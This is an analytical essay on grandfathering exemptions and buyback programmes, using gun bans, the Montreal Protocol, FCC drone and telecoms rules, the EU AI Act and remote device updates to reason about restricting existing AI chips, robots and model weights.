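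| | Accident would cost $700,000 | Accident would cost $900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old device | 7% × $700,000 = $49,000 | 7% × $900,000 = $63,000 |
| Buy the best new device | $20,000 + 5% × $700,000 = $55,000 | $22,000 + 4% × $900,000 = $58,000 |
| Better rule for the existing firm | Exempt it | Make it buy the new device |

Other costs can reverse either answer. If the firm could sell its old device for $10,000, the $700,000 case would favour replacement. If installing the new device cost an extra $8,000, the $900,000 case would favour an exemption.

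The same reasoning applies to a ban on a whole product. Suppose a household robot costs 10 to build, gives its owner use worth 14 over its life, and causes an expected harm of 6 to other people. Nobody should build another, because 14 − 10 − 6 = −2. But a ban cannot recover the cost of a newly built robot, and keeping that robot is worth 14 − 6 = 8. If the build cost and the value of use stay the same, a ban on new sales that exempts existing robots is the best policy when the harm is between 4 and 14. Below 4, new robots are worth building, and above 14, the ban should cover existing robots too. People who think an AI system could cause a catastrophe put the harm far above the value of keeping it, so they have no reason to accept an exemption.

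Shavell's argument applies only to precautions that last. A driver can slow down as soon as the speed limit changes, so nobody exempts people who learned to drive under the old limit. A government could therefore let a data centre keep its chips and still apply new rules to the models it trains. The argument is also weaker if the owner took no precautions before, because a new device then brings its full benefit. Few AI chips were built to an AI safety standard, so their owners would have to argue for an exemption mainly from the cost of adapting them.

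Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, is more sceptical of relief for existing owners, arguing that a change in the law is much like any other business risk and that markets usually handle such risks more efficiently than governments do. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares kinds of relief. Owners who expect an exemption will invest too much, as will those who expect compensation. But a government that pays compensation can at least stop the harm at once, whereas exempt producers continue causing it. Delaying the law is worse still, because it lets newcomers in as well, and they will hurry to buy if everything bought before the deadline is exempt.

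Shavell replies that the general case against exemptions holds only under *strict liability*, where people pay for all the harm they cause. Owners would then replace a device whenever the replacement was worth its cost, and an exemption from liability would only weaken that incentive. He thinks exemptions can be efficient under ordinary regulation, where a legislature or agency sets the standard. Strict liability could work poorly for AI, since a company that caused a disaster might be unable to pay for the harm.

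As with compensation, a legislature can prevent a last-minute rush to buy by exempting only what people owned on the day it announced the ban. This would not stop earlier purchases by people who guessed that a ban was coming.

An exemption can also last much longer than lawmakers intended. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 exempted existing power plants from the standards for new ones. Shavell reported in 2008 that many of these plants were still running and produced most of the air pollution from electricity generation. A plant lost its exemption if its owner made a major modification that significantly increased emissions, but routine maintenance was allowed. Owners therefore had a reason to keep repairing old plants, and they fought the government in court over what counted as routine.

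### How fast an exempted stock shrinks

If sales stop completely, the number of units left after *t* years is

S(*t*) = S₀(1 − *r*)^*t*,

where S₀ is the number in use when sales stop and *r* is the share that retires each year. If 20 per cent retire each year, 33 per cent remain after five years, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. If only 2 per cent retire each year, 90 per cent remain.

| Technology | Share retiring each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Time until half are gone |
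|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, if owners replace them as usual | 20% | 33% | 11% | 3 years |
| AI chips, if owners keep them until they fail | 9% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| Drones | 20% | 33% | 11% | 3 years |
| Cars | 5% | 77% | 60% | 14 years |
| Guns | 2% | 90% | 82% | 34 years |

These rates are rough. The figure for cars is close to the scrappage rates that the data company S&P Global Mobility has published for the United States in recent years. Estimates of the American gun stock often assume that only 1 or 2 per cent of guns disappear each year. The drone figure is a guess, based on the assumption that a drone lasts about five years before its battery wears out or its owner crashes it.

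For chips, the 20 per cent rate comes from accounting. In their annual reports, Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over six years, and Amazon shortened the period to five years for some of its servers in 2025. But companies often retire working chips because better ones have come out. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) listed 148 faulty chips and 72 memory faults during 54 days of training on a cluster of 16,384 chips. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, which is unlikely, the loss would be about 9 per cent a year. A ban on new chips would remove the usual reason to replace old ones, so existing chips would probably go out of use more slowly than before.

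Even a rapid fall in the number of chips would not stop people from running old models. Model weights don't wear out, and a person who has downloaded open weights needs only enough working hardware to run one copy. Having fewer chips would do more to limit the training of large new models, which takes thousands of chips at once, but better training methods could offset some of the loss. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for five years, the remaining third of the chips could train about 60 times as many models of that level as the full stock could at the start. Progress would probably slow under a ban, because researchers need chips to find better methods.

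### Machine guns and refrigerators

The 1986 law that banned new machine guns for American civilians is one of the clearest cases of grandfathering. Civilians could keep any machine gun lawfully registered by 19 May 1986, and they could still sell it to an approved buyer. The House of Representatives had voted for the ban in April, so manufacturers had several weeks to register more guns. They also registered small parts that convert an ordinary rifle into a machine gun, because the law counts each such part as a machine gun.

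Forty years later, civilians can still lawfully trade about 175,000 of these guns. A rifle that cost around a thousand dollars before the freeze can now sell for more than thirty thousand. Kaplow's analysis predicts this kind of gain, since exempt owners hold something that nobody can make any more. The gain also gives owners good reason to maintain their guns. They can replace a worn barrel or bolt because the registration belongs to the receiver, the gun's central frame. Canada's handgun freeze is harsher. Most owners may keep their guns but cannot sell them to other private individuals, so the stock should shrink as owners die.

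The American freeze was easy to enforce against lawful owners because machine guns had been on a federal register since 1934. An officer could look up a gun and learn whether it was exempt. The freeze did much less to stop illegal manufacture. ATF reported that police forces had recovered 5,454 machine-gun conversion devices between 2017 and 2021, compared with 814 in the previous five years. Some of these devices can be made on a 3D printer. Advanced AI chips are far harder to make, so there would be less illegal production under a freeze, but no public register would show which chips were exempt.

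The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the supply of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, but not the ownership of products containing them. These products included refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. Governments agreed to cut each country's production and consumption of CFCs. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which left out the gas already inside people's appliances. Rich countries ended nearly all new supply by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, but households could keep using the refrigerators they already owned.

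The ban still affected owners who needed repairs, because mechanics had to use recycled or stockpiled CFCs, which became scarcer and more expensive. The United States began taxing CFCs in 1990 and applied the tax to stocks that dealers already held, which made buying early less profitable. Smugglers still brought CFCs into the country for several years.

Old equipment went on leaking CFCs after new sales were banned. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone layer and climate* (Lickley et al., 2020) estimated that the CFCs still held in old products could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years. The world could accept that delay because ozone damage builds up gradually from many small leaks. A similar policy would suit AI harms that grow with the number of devices, such as household robots recording visitors. It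 would not protect against a system that could cause a disaster on its own, because that system might be exempt.

The Montreal Protocol also benefited because relatively few chemical companies made CFCs. Even fewer firms make advanced AI chips, so governments could cut off the supply without dealing with every owner. They would still need the states where those firms operate to agree.

### Foreign-made drones

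On 22 December 2025 the American telecoms regulator, the FCC, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment that threatens national security. The FCC has power over drones because they use radio. Wiley Rein's *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications for Sweeping Prohibition of Foreign-Made Drones* explains that the FCC denies new radio approvals to listed equipment. Without an approval, nobody may import a new model or sell it in the United States.

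The law firm Pillsbury describes this as the first entry on the list to exclude a whole category of product. As first adopted, the entry even covered drones that American companies made abroad. An FCC fact sheet gives the security agencies' reasons, which included attacks, surveillance, data theft and American dependence on foreign suppliers. The same concerns apply to drones already in use, but the listing does not restrict those, and people may keep flying any drone they bought lawfully.

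The drone rule also lets shops keep importing and selling every model that the FCC approved before the listing. The machine-gun freeze exempted individual guns rather than models, so the lawful stock could never grow. The number of drones of an exempt model, however, could rise for years. If a company sells *n* drones a year and a share *r* of those in use is retired each year, the number in use moves towards *n*/*r*. With 1,000 drones in use, yearly sales of 300 and a retirement rate of 20 per cent, the number would grow towards 1,500.

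A manufacturer can lose the exemption if it improves its product. Goodwin (2025), another law firm, warns that a modified version of an approved drone may need a new approval, which the FCC could refuse. This gives the company a reason to keep selling the old design, just as power companies had a reason to keep patching old plants. The rule could even discourage a modification that fixes a security flaw, which the government would want.

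The FCC has since narrowed the ban. According to Steptoe, drones are exempt until 1 January 2028 if they are on a list cleared by the defence department or meet a federal standard for American-made goods. That standard requires a drone to be built in the United States, with domestic components making up more than 65 per cent of its cost. The exemption for older models could also end, because the FCC adopted a procedure in October 2025 that lets it stop further imports and sales of equipment it has already approved. Existing owners are more secure, because the procedure does not cover the use of devices people have already bought.

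### Older systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, amended in July 2026, contains a similar exemption. The act imposes duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or as safety components in regulated products. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before these duties begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption is from safety duties rather than a ban on sales, but it raises the same problem of older systems that do not meet the new standard.

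| What was on the market | Cut-off date | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in fields such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
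| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Must mark their output by 2 December 2026 |
| Systems for practices the act prohibits | None | No exemption |

The rules for older systems are stricter where legislators saw more danger. A company may keep selling an older hiring system, but it may not keep selling a system for a prohibited practice, even if that system was on the market before the ban. This matches the robot example, where an exemption makes sense for moderate harms but not for severe ones. The marking rule gives older systems a short delay instead of a permanent exemption. According to the law firm Cobalt, nobody has to mark material that was already in circulation before 2 August 2026.

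The exemption for high-risk systems applies to the model rather than the individual unit, as it does for American drones. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that once a company has lawfully put one unit on the market before the cut-off, it may sell more units of the same type and model without meeting the new duties, provided the design stays the same. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a single early sale could exempt sales to thousands of later customers.

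The 2026 amendment also gave companies more time to make that first sale. It postponed the duties for hiring systems and similar uses by sixteen months from 2 August 2026, because technical standards were late and legislators wanted to give companies time. Kaplow worried about this combination of a delay and an exemption for everything that arrives before the deadline. The European Commission had proposed a flexible start that depended on when the standards were ready. The Council and Parliament chose fixed dates, which make planning easier, but companies also know exactly how long they have to qualify for the exemption.

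The exemption may not last long for many products, because AI developers revise their systems often and a significant change brings all the duties into force. The effect will depend on how regulators and courts distinguish a significant change from an ordinary update. A company that sells a stable product, such as a scoring tool for job applications, could keep it exempt for much longer than a company that regularly replaces its product's underlying model.

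### Why the video recorder escaped

Sony began selling its Betamax home video recorder in the United States in 1975. Universal and Disney sued the next year, arguing that Sony was responsible for customers who copied their films and programmes from television. An appeals court agreed in 1981, which put the sale of the machines at risk. The Supreme Court reversed that decision five to four in *Sony v. Universal* (1984).

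The majority held that a company may sell copying equipment that is capable of substantial lawful uses. People mainly used the Betamax to record a programme and watch it later, which the Court considered fair use. Some broadcasters and sports leagues had also said they didn't mind viewers recording their programmes. A ban would have deprived people of these uses to prevent unlawful copying.

Millions of Americans owned video recorders by then, and the justices in the majority pointed out that Congress had never made it unlawful for viewers to copy programmes at home. Widespread ownership may have made the Court more cautious. Papers released later show that most justices leaned towards holding Sony liable before the Court ordered a second hearing. But the number of owners was not part of the legal test, and the studios had never asked for the recorders back. They had named one Betamax owner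 as a defendant but sought nothing from him.

Later cases suggest that popularity alone gives little protection in court. The music-sharing service Napster had tens of millions of users and some lawful uses, but it lost in court and shut down in 2001. Napster knew about the illegal copying and could block it through the central index it ran. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled against two companies whose file-sharing software also had many users, citing strong evidence that they had encouraged people to infringe copyright. Lawful uses therefore explain Sony's victory better than widespread ownership does, though even lawful uses do not protect a company that encourages unlawful ones.

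Ownership probably mattered more in Congress than in court. Film companies asked for a royalty on recorders and blank tapes, which would have raised prices for millions of households, and Congress never enacted one. A household robot or an AI chip has many lawful uses, so its maker could cite *Sony* if a copyright owner sued over what customers did with it. The decision would not protect the maker from a new statute, because the Court was interpreting copyright law and left Congress free to change it.

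## Recovering devices already in private hands

A ban on new sales leaves existing devices with their owners, often for decades. To recover those devices, a government has to find the people who hold them and get them to hand them over. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from gun bans, because several countries have banned models that people owned lawfully and then set up *buybacks*, which pay owners to surrender them.

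The usual measure of success is the share of items recovered, which is the number collected divided by the number in private hands when the ban began. Officials count the collected items as they destroy them, but they often have to guess how many were in private hands. A low share can therefore mean that many owners refused or just that officials overestimated the total.

### Three completed gun buybacks

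In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, ministers from every Australian government agreed to ban self-loading rifles and self-loading or pump-action shotguns, and to pay the owners. The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) records that the scheme took in about 640,000 guns in a year and paid owners A$304 million, or roughly A$475 a gun. The states received another A$57 million for running costs. The federal government paid for all this by temporarily raising an income tax that helps fund health care.

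Nobody knew how many of these guns Australians had owned. Reuter and Mouzos (2003), in *Australia*, write that the earlier licensing rules varied from state to state. According to an abstract of their study by the American Office of Justice Programs, Australia recovered 643,726 guns, between 40 and 80 per cent of the total. The original stock could therefore have been from 800,000 to 1.6 million.

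People also brought in items for payment that the planners had not expected, including guns that had been illegal for years and large quantities of spare parts. The Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon. Federal officials had told the states they would reimburse such payments, although the law did not cover them. The auditors estimated that at least A$7.5 million went on items outside the original law, which Parliament then had to amend.

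Britain's handgun ban of 1997 brought in more than 162,000 handguns and 700 tons of ammunition, according to Reuter and Mouzos. Compensation cost about £90 million and administration £8 million. The police knew who owned the guns because every lawful owner needed a certificate listing their guns. The government had estimated that people legally held about 200,000 handguns, which would put the share recovered near 80 per cent. Owners could also sell their guns abroad or have them deactivated, which accounts for some of the rest.

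Even the British figures differ. The number of guns on certificates fell by 109,000 between 1996 and 1997, but Reuter and Mouzos cite another count of about 135,000 handguns surrendered. Collection continued into 1998, which may explain part of the gap.

New Zealand's Parliament banned most semi-automatic guns within four weeks of the March 2019 shootings at two Christchurch mosques, in which a gunman killed 51 people. From July to December, police held 605 collection events, where an assessor priced each gun and a machine then bent it in three places. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* reports that 61,332 guns had been collected or modified by February 2020. Police estimates of the original stock ranged from 54,910 to 240,000, so the share recovered could be anywhere from 26 per cent to nearly all.

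A team of economists told the police that even a large investment would not produce a reliable estimate of the number of banned guns. Import records didn't separate the banned guns from the others, and an owner could turn a legal rifle into a banned one by changing a part, such as the magazine.

The police did have records for one group, about 15,000 military-style semi-automatics whose owners had needed a special endorsement on their licence. Owners handed in 67 per cent of these. Another 28 per cent were going through the dealers' scheme, a special valuation or an application to keep the gun, for example for pest control. That left 817 guns, or 5 per cent, for the police to trace.

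The *Auditor-General's overview* put expected compensation at about NZ$120 million. Administration cost up to NZ$35 million, nearly twice the budget, because the police made their estimate before they knew what the computer system would cost.

### Canada's unfinished buyback

In May 2020 the Canadian cabinet banned more than 1,500 models of what it called assault-style firearms. Later additions brought the total to more than 2,500. Individual owners could not apply for compensation until January 2026, and then had until 31 March to declare their guns.

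*Liberal gun ‘buyback’ hits roadblock*, from Juno News, which opposes the programme, reports figures the government gave a Conservative member of parliament. By 9 June, individuals had declared 68,793 guns, or 41 per cent of the estimated 166,555 they held. A declaration is only an offer to surrender a gun or have it deactivated, and the government has published no count of guns collected from individuals. Collection has clearly begun, though, since Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* cites federal spending data from the end of September 2026 for that sum.

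The official estimate of the number of banned guns is doubtful. The government estimated that individuals and businesses held about 180,000 in total, of which only some 13,000 would belong to businesses. But by June businesses had claimed compensation for 74,073. Unless the two figures cover different sets of guns, the estimate for businesses was far too low, and the one for individuals may be too. Ottawa earlier gave a range of 125,000 to 175,000 for individuals, which would make the declared share 39 to 55 per cent. Mauser, in *Ottawa is spending billions to disarm law-abiding Canadians*, cites estimates of up to 500,000, which would reduce that share to 14 per cent. He is a critic of the ban, and a higher estimate makes the programme look worse.

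An amnesty protects owners from prosecution until they have to comply. It was due to end in April 2022, but the government extended it to October 2023, then October 2025, then October 2026, according to the Western Standard's *Less than half of banned ‘assault style’ firearms declared*. In March 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban. In June, Bronskill (2026) reported in *Feds extend gun amnesty while Supreme Court case plays out* that the government had since extended the amnesty again. It now runs until 90 days after the court's ruling, which Juno News expects in 2027.

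The government did not reopen the compensation programme to match. In late October the public safety minister confirmed that the programme was nearly over (Dhaliwal, 2026, *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*). If the court upholds the ban, people who did not declare their guns will have to give them up, export them or deactivate them without payment. The maximum penalty for keeping one is ten years in prison.

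### Australia after the Bondi attack

In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah festival on Bondi Beach in Sydney. One of them legally owned six guns. The federal government announced Australia's largest buyback since 1996, but this one mainly targets people who own many guns. New South Wales, which includes Sydney, is limiting recreational hunters to four guns each and most farmers and sport shooters to ten.

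Only two of Australia's states and territories have joined the national gun buyback. New South Wales signed up first, and the Australian Capital Territory followed in August 2026, according to SBS News' *ACT signs on to federal firearms buyback scheme* (2026). Together they hold 29 per cent of the country's 4.1 million recorded guns, based on figures in the Department of Home Affairs' *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws*. Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory refused to join. Western Australia had already run its own two-year buyback, which collected more than 83,000 guns, according to the WA Government's *Buyback ends with more than 83,000 firearms surrendered*.

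New South Wales began collecting guns under its buyback scheme on 2 November 2026. In the first month, owners surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The state could receive up to 274,000 guns, according to Orange City Life's *Buyback bookings*. The first month's surrenders were 0.7 per cent of that number, and the share would rise to 4 per cent if everyone who applied follows through.

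The low share is weak evidence of how owners will respond. Only six police stations were taking guns in November, and they had filled every appointment. Owners also have reasons to wait. The first phase pays at most A$1,000 a gun, while a second phase, due in early 2027, will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable ones. UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales* reports that existing owners do not yet have to surrender anything, because officials are still settling the exemptions. The state's main opposition parties have promised to scrap the limits for farmers and sport shooters if they win the March 2027 election.

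### Telecoms equipment and pinball machines

Governments have also removed property that businesses used to earn money. In a law passed in early 2020, Congress told the FCC to reimburse carriers with up to 2 million customers for removing and replacing network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A second law that December provided the first funding, $1.9 billion, and made some larger carriers eligible, according to the Congressional Research Service.

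The carriers' approved costs came to $4.98 billion. The FCC could pay only about 39.5 per cent of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). Congress waited until December 2024 to let the agency borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 from an auction of radio frequencies.

With full funding, most carriers had until 8 May 2026 to finish the work. By June, carriers had certified completion for 53 of 126 applications, or 42 per cent, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Most of the others received extensions. The FCC had approved claims for $1.49 billion, less than a third of the expected total.

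Carriers also faced problems besides money. In the latest updates, 35 per cent reported trouble getting replacement equipment, and smaller numbers blamed a shortage of workers, bad weather or slow permits. A carrier that breaks the rules may have to repay everything it received and may lose access to other FCC programmes. The one recent fine the FCC describes was much milder, a proposed $14,000 for a company that had refused to let inspectors in.

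In this programme, cost delayed a removal that Congress had already approved. The FCC had made the carriers' duty to remove the equipment depend on Congress providing money, and the carriers repeatedly named the funding shortfall as an obstacle. Congress paid for replacements because it wanted rural phone service to continue. The Constitution did not require it to pay that much, since the market value of second-hand Huawei equipment would have been far below the cost of a new network.

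New York City paid owners nothing when it removed their pinball machines. In January 1942, after a court treated the machines as gambling devices, Mayor Fiorello La Guardia ordered the police to seize them. Officers took thousands from shops, bars and bowling alleys, and La Guardia smashed some with a sledgehammer for the newspapers. The police could find the machines fairly easily because owners had to put them where customers could see them. Some operators moved their machines into back rooms, and there is no reliable count of the share the police recovered. The ban lasted until 1976, when a player named Roger Sharpe showed the city council that the game took skill.

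### The cases compared

The table compares these cases. Each share depends on the estimate of the original stock, except the telecoms programme's, which is the proportion of applications that carriers had completed.

| Case | Items recovered | Register | Payment | Penalty for keeping the item | Time taken | Cost | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | About 640,000 guns | In some states | About A$475 a gun on average | Varied by state | 12 months | A$304m to owners; A$57m to states | 40–80%; *very uncertain stock* |
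| Britain, 1997–98 | Over 162,000 handguns | Yes | About £560 a gun on average | Up to 10 years in prison | About 8 months, in two stages | £90m; £8m administration | About 80%; *fairly reliable stock* |
| New Zealand, 2019 | 61,332 guns, including modified ones | Only for military-style semi-automatics | Set by model and condition | Up to 5 years in prison | 5 months | About NZ$120m; up to NZ$35m administration | 26% to nearly all; recorded guns: 67% handed in, 95% accounted for |
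| Canada, from 2020 | 68,793 declared by individuals; 74,073 claimed by businesses | For some models | About C$1,300 a gun for businesses | Up to 10 years in prison, once the amnesty ends | Over 6 years, unfinished | C$58m to individuals and C$96m to businesses so far; C$742m budget | 41% of individuals' guns declared; *14–55% on other estimates* |
| New South Wales, from 2026 | 1,949 guns in the first month | Yes | A$450–1,000; later up to A$10,000 | None yet for exceeding the new limits | 12 months planned | Half state, half federal; total unknown | 0.7% of the guns expected |
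| Huawei and ZTE equipment, United States | Equipment under 53 of 126 applications | Carriers' own lists | Cost of removal and replacement | Repayment, exclusion from FCC programmes | Over 6 years, unfinished | $4.98bn approved; $1.49bn in claims | 42% of applications |
| Pinball machines, New York, 1942 | Thousands | None needed for machines on display | None | Seizure, possible prosecution | Weeks for the main raids | Nothing to owners | *Unknown* |

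### What goes with high recovery

The seven cases differ on too many factors to prove much about any single cause. Comparisons within one country are more useful because they hold some of these factors constant.

New Zealand provides the best evidence about registers, because the same law, deadline and police force applied to recorded and unrecorded guns. The police could account for 95 per cent of the recorded guns, but nobody knows what share of the unrecorded ones came in. This shows that a register makes recovery measurable. It also suggests that a register raises recovery, since an owner whose gun is on a list knows that an officer may come and ask about it. But the owners of recorded guns had also passed extra checks to get their special licences, so they may have been more likely to obey anyway.

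The New Zealand police drew the same lesson. In the Office of the Auditor-General's *Progress in addressing audit findings from the 2020 firearms buy-back and amnesty*, they report that they have stopped trying to estimate the original stock. They are instead building a register of all lawfully held guns, which opened in 2023 and should be complete in 2028. A government that starts a register only when it decides on a ban may wait several years for a full list, and owners who expect the ban have a reason to stay off it.

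Police also have to follow up the records. South Australian police spent two years looking for guns that owners had not surrendered after Port Arthur, and stopped with hundreds of banned guns still in circulation, according to The Advertiser's *End to Gun Buyback Chase* (1999). Owners in the state had handed in 52,365 guns, so few remained by comparison, but the police evidently thought finding them was not worth more of their time.

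Australia's two gun buybacks show the difference political agreement makes, because the basic law of ownership was the same both times. The country's constitution has long required the federal government to give "just terms" for property it acquires. In 1996 every state and territory took part, and all had passed the new gun laws within about a year. As of 2026, only two jurisdictions have joined the new federal scheme. The newer measure is also harder to defend to owners, since it implies that a hunter's fifth rifle is too dangerous to keep but the first four are not. Orange City Life's *Buyback looms as premier backs 'good people' with guns* quotes the Queensland premier's complaint that the scheme punishes innocent people.

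Speed may matter because a delay gives owners a reason to hold on. Suppose an owner values a gun at *V* and the government offers *P*. The owner can surrender it now and receive *P*, or wait in the hope that a court or a new government cancels the ban. If that happens with probability *q*, the owner keeps the gun. Otherwise, the owner has to give it up later without payment. Waiting is then worth *qV*, so it pays to wait if

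*q* > *P*/*V*.

An owner who is offered C$1,300 for a gun they value at C$2,000 should wait only if the chance of cancellation is above 65 per cent. For an heirloom they value at C$6,500, the threshold is 20 per cent. The calculation assumes that an amnesty protects the owner in the meantime, as it does in Canada. Owners in New Zealand had much less reason to wait, since nearly every member of Parliament had voted for the ban and the collection ended nine months after the attack.

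Some owners will not comply even by the final deadline. They weigh the value of the gun against the chance of getting caught and the punishment. A severe penalty has little effect if nobody is likely to find the gun, so a register and a prison sentence work better together than either alone.

Recovering a high share of devices does not guarantee more safety. Reuter and Mouzos called the Australian programme a buyback of "low-risk guns", because criminals had seldom used the banned types. They found modest effects on violent crime and suicide, although no mass murder in the next five years involved a gun. Careful owners, whose guns were the least likely to hurt anyone, are the most likely to hand things in.

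### Canada as a test of property rights

Canada has the slowest of the gun programmes even though its constitution does not protect property, which suggests that legal property rights are not the main obstacle to removal. New Zealand also has no constitutional right to property, but it finished collecting within a year, so removal can be either quick or slow without such a right.

The gun owners in the case before the Supreme Court of Canada argue that the cabinet exceeded its powers under the Criminal Code when it banned guns that licensed people had used lawfully. This argument does not depend on ownership. A Federal Court judge rejected it in 2023. If the owners win, Parliament could still pass the ban itself. People can delay a removal for years by suing over who had the authority to order it, even in countries that give owners no right to compensation.

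Canada illustrates several other obstacles, including a shortage of records. The country stopped registering ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012 but kept registering more tightly controlled models such as the AR-15. Canada's gun ban covers both kinds, so the government could compare how many owners of each declared their guns. A large gap would be good evidence that the lack of registration reduced declarations.

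Distrust is another obstacle. A 2023 internal government study, quoted in the Western Standard, found that gun owners often thought the programme wasteful because it did nothing about smuggled guns. Most did not see themselves or their friends as a major factor in gun crime. The main owners' lobby then urged people who had declared guns to withdraw. Wilson (2026), in *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP*, complains that the number of guns the government would pay for kept changing, from 136,000 to 151,000 and then 155,000. All three figures are below the official estimate of how many guns individuals held, so an owner could reasonably doubt that the money would last.

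Enforcement has been weak throughout. Under the amnesty, owners who keep a banned gun locked away have faced no penalty since 2020. Alberta and Saskatchewan are not taking part, and Quebec agreed to coordinate collection only after Ottawa promised to cover up to C$12.4 million of its costs. In a recording leaked in September 2025, the public safety minister talked about how hard the programme would be to enforce. He later called his comments misguided.

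Attachment to the guns probably also contributes, but it cannot explain the difference between countries. The New Zealand auditors described owners who were distressed to give up family heirlooms they had always used lawfully. Even so, 93 per cent of the people interviewed at collection events there called the experience positive, though the interviews excluded everyone who stayed away.

The Canadian test separates the effect of a legal right to property from other causes, but not the effect of the belief that people deserve to keep what they bought. That belief helps explain why the government offered money that the constitution did not require, and why two provinces refused to help. Owners can have considerable political influence without a legal right to their property, especially in a federation where the central government needs local police.

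A constitutional right to payment could also have either sped up or delayed surrender. The president of the owners' lobby told Dhaliwal that he expected the government to break its promises on compensation, and a legal guarantee would have addressed that fear. But it would also have made waiting more attractive, because an owner who will receive *P* even after losing in court can expect *qV* + (1 − *q*)*P* from waiting. That is more than *P* whenever the gun is worth more to the owner than the offer. Such a guarantee speeds up surrender only if the government also sets a final date and keeps to it.

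### How AI devices differ from guns

A government would find many AI owners more easily than gun owners. A data centre with thousands of chips is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. The maker of a household robot like NEO sends it software updates and may know each customer's address. The maker's records could serve as a rough register of owners, although they would miss private resales. Unlike a rifle, a robot might also be something its maker can disable without collecting it.

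Open weights are harder to recover than guns because a person who surrenders the file may keep a copy. The share of copies recovered has no clear meaning if nobody can count them and anyone can make more.

The risk from guns grows roughly with the number in circulation, so removing 80 per cent is far better than removing 40 per cent. The risk from AI chips also depends on who holds the remainder, because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Suppose a buyback recovers 800,000 out of a million chips. A single company that kept the other 200,000 could train several large models, but if 20,000 owners kept ten each, hardly any of them could train one. A buyback of chips should therefore be judged by the largest group of chips left in private hands as well as by the share recovered.

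AI chips also go out of use faster than guns. A rifle that Canada banned in 2020 is as dangerous today as it was then. If 20 per cent of the remaining AI chips go out of use each year, only about 26 per cent would be left after six years, the time Canada has spent on its programme. A slow buyback of chips would cost less because fewer would be left to buy, but most of the chips would have been used until they were retired.

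Any programme would have to define what it was collecting, and it would face a worse version of New Zealand's problem with interchangeable parts. An ordinary graphics card can run many AI models, and a software update can give a robot new abilities overnight. A loose definition would also encourage people to sell the government their junk, as the owners of the aircraft cannon did. If the price list ignored age, people would hand in large numbers of old chips with almost no resale value.

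The loss to owners may be larger too. Most of the guns were for sport, hunting or collections, and an owner could often keep another model. Someone who relies on a robot for daily care, or a hospital that runs its records through an AI model, needs a substitute before giving it up. The American carriers were in that position, and replacing their equipment cost far more and took far longer than destroying it would have. A government that wanted an AI service to disappear would not have to pay for a replacement, but the people who depended on the service would then bear that cost.

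Finally, most of these gun bans followed a widely publicized massacre in which the weapon's role was obvious. A government might restrict AI because of a forecast that experts dispute. Owners would then have more reason to expect the restriction to be reversed, and in the calculation above, a higher chance of reversal makes more of them wait. A restriction that followed a serious AI accident would be closer to the Australian and New Zealand cases, but it would come too late for some of the dangers people fear from AI.

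## Devices and models that can, or cannot, be changed after sale

Unlike gun makers, the makers of AI systems often keep some control over their products after sale, so the power to remove a system often belongs to whoever controls its software, who may not be its owner. A family can own a household robot outright and still be unable to stop its maker from shutting it down. Nobody can shut down a published model file this way, even if it has no owner.

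### How makers change devices they have sold

Remote updates work in much the same way on a car, a phone or a robot vacuum cleaner. The device contacts the maker's server from time to time and reports which software it has. If there is a newer version, the server sends it with a digital signature made with a secret key that only the maker has. The device checks the signature against a public key stored in it at the factory, then installs the new version and restarts. Many devices reject software without a valid signature, so the maker decides which programs they run even though the buyer owns them. Some also block a return to an older version.

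A maker can use a software update to remove a function from a device it has already sold. In early 2022, Tesla used an update to remove a setting that had let about 54,000 cars roll slowly through stop signs. A maker can also stop a device from working by shutting down the servers it depends on. Embodied sold Moxie, a $799 robot companion for children that used a language model in the cloud to hold conversations. When Embodied ran out of money in December 2024, it warned parents that the robots would soon stop working. It later released an update that let owners connect Moxie to a program on their own computers, so some of the robots kept working after the company closed.

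Samsung disabled a product that people still wanted to use. Its Galaxy Note 7 phones sometimes caught fire, and in 2016 it recalled about 1.9 million of them in the United States, offering a refund or another phone. By December, owners had returned more than 93 per cent. Samsung then sent the remaining phones an update that stopped them from charging, whereas no gun buyback has had a comparable way to disable the guns that owners kept. The network operator Verizon at first refused to deliver the update because customers with no other phone would be unable to call for help, but delivered it in January 2017.

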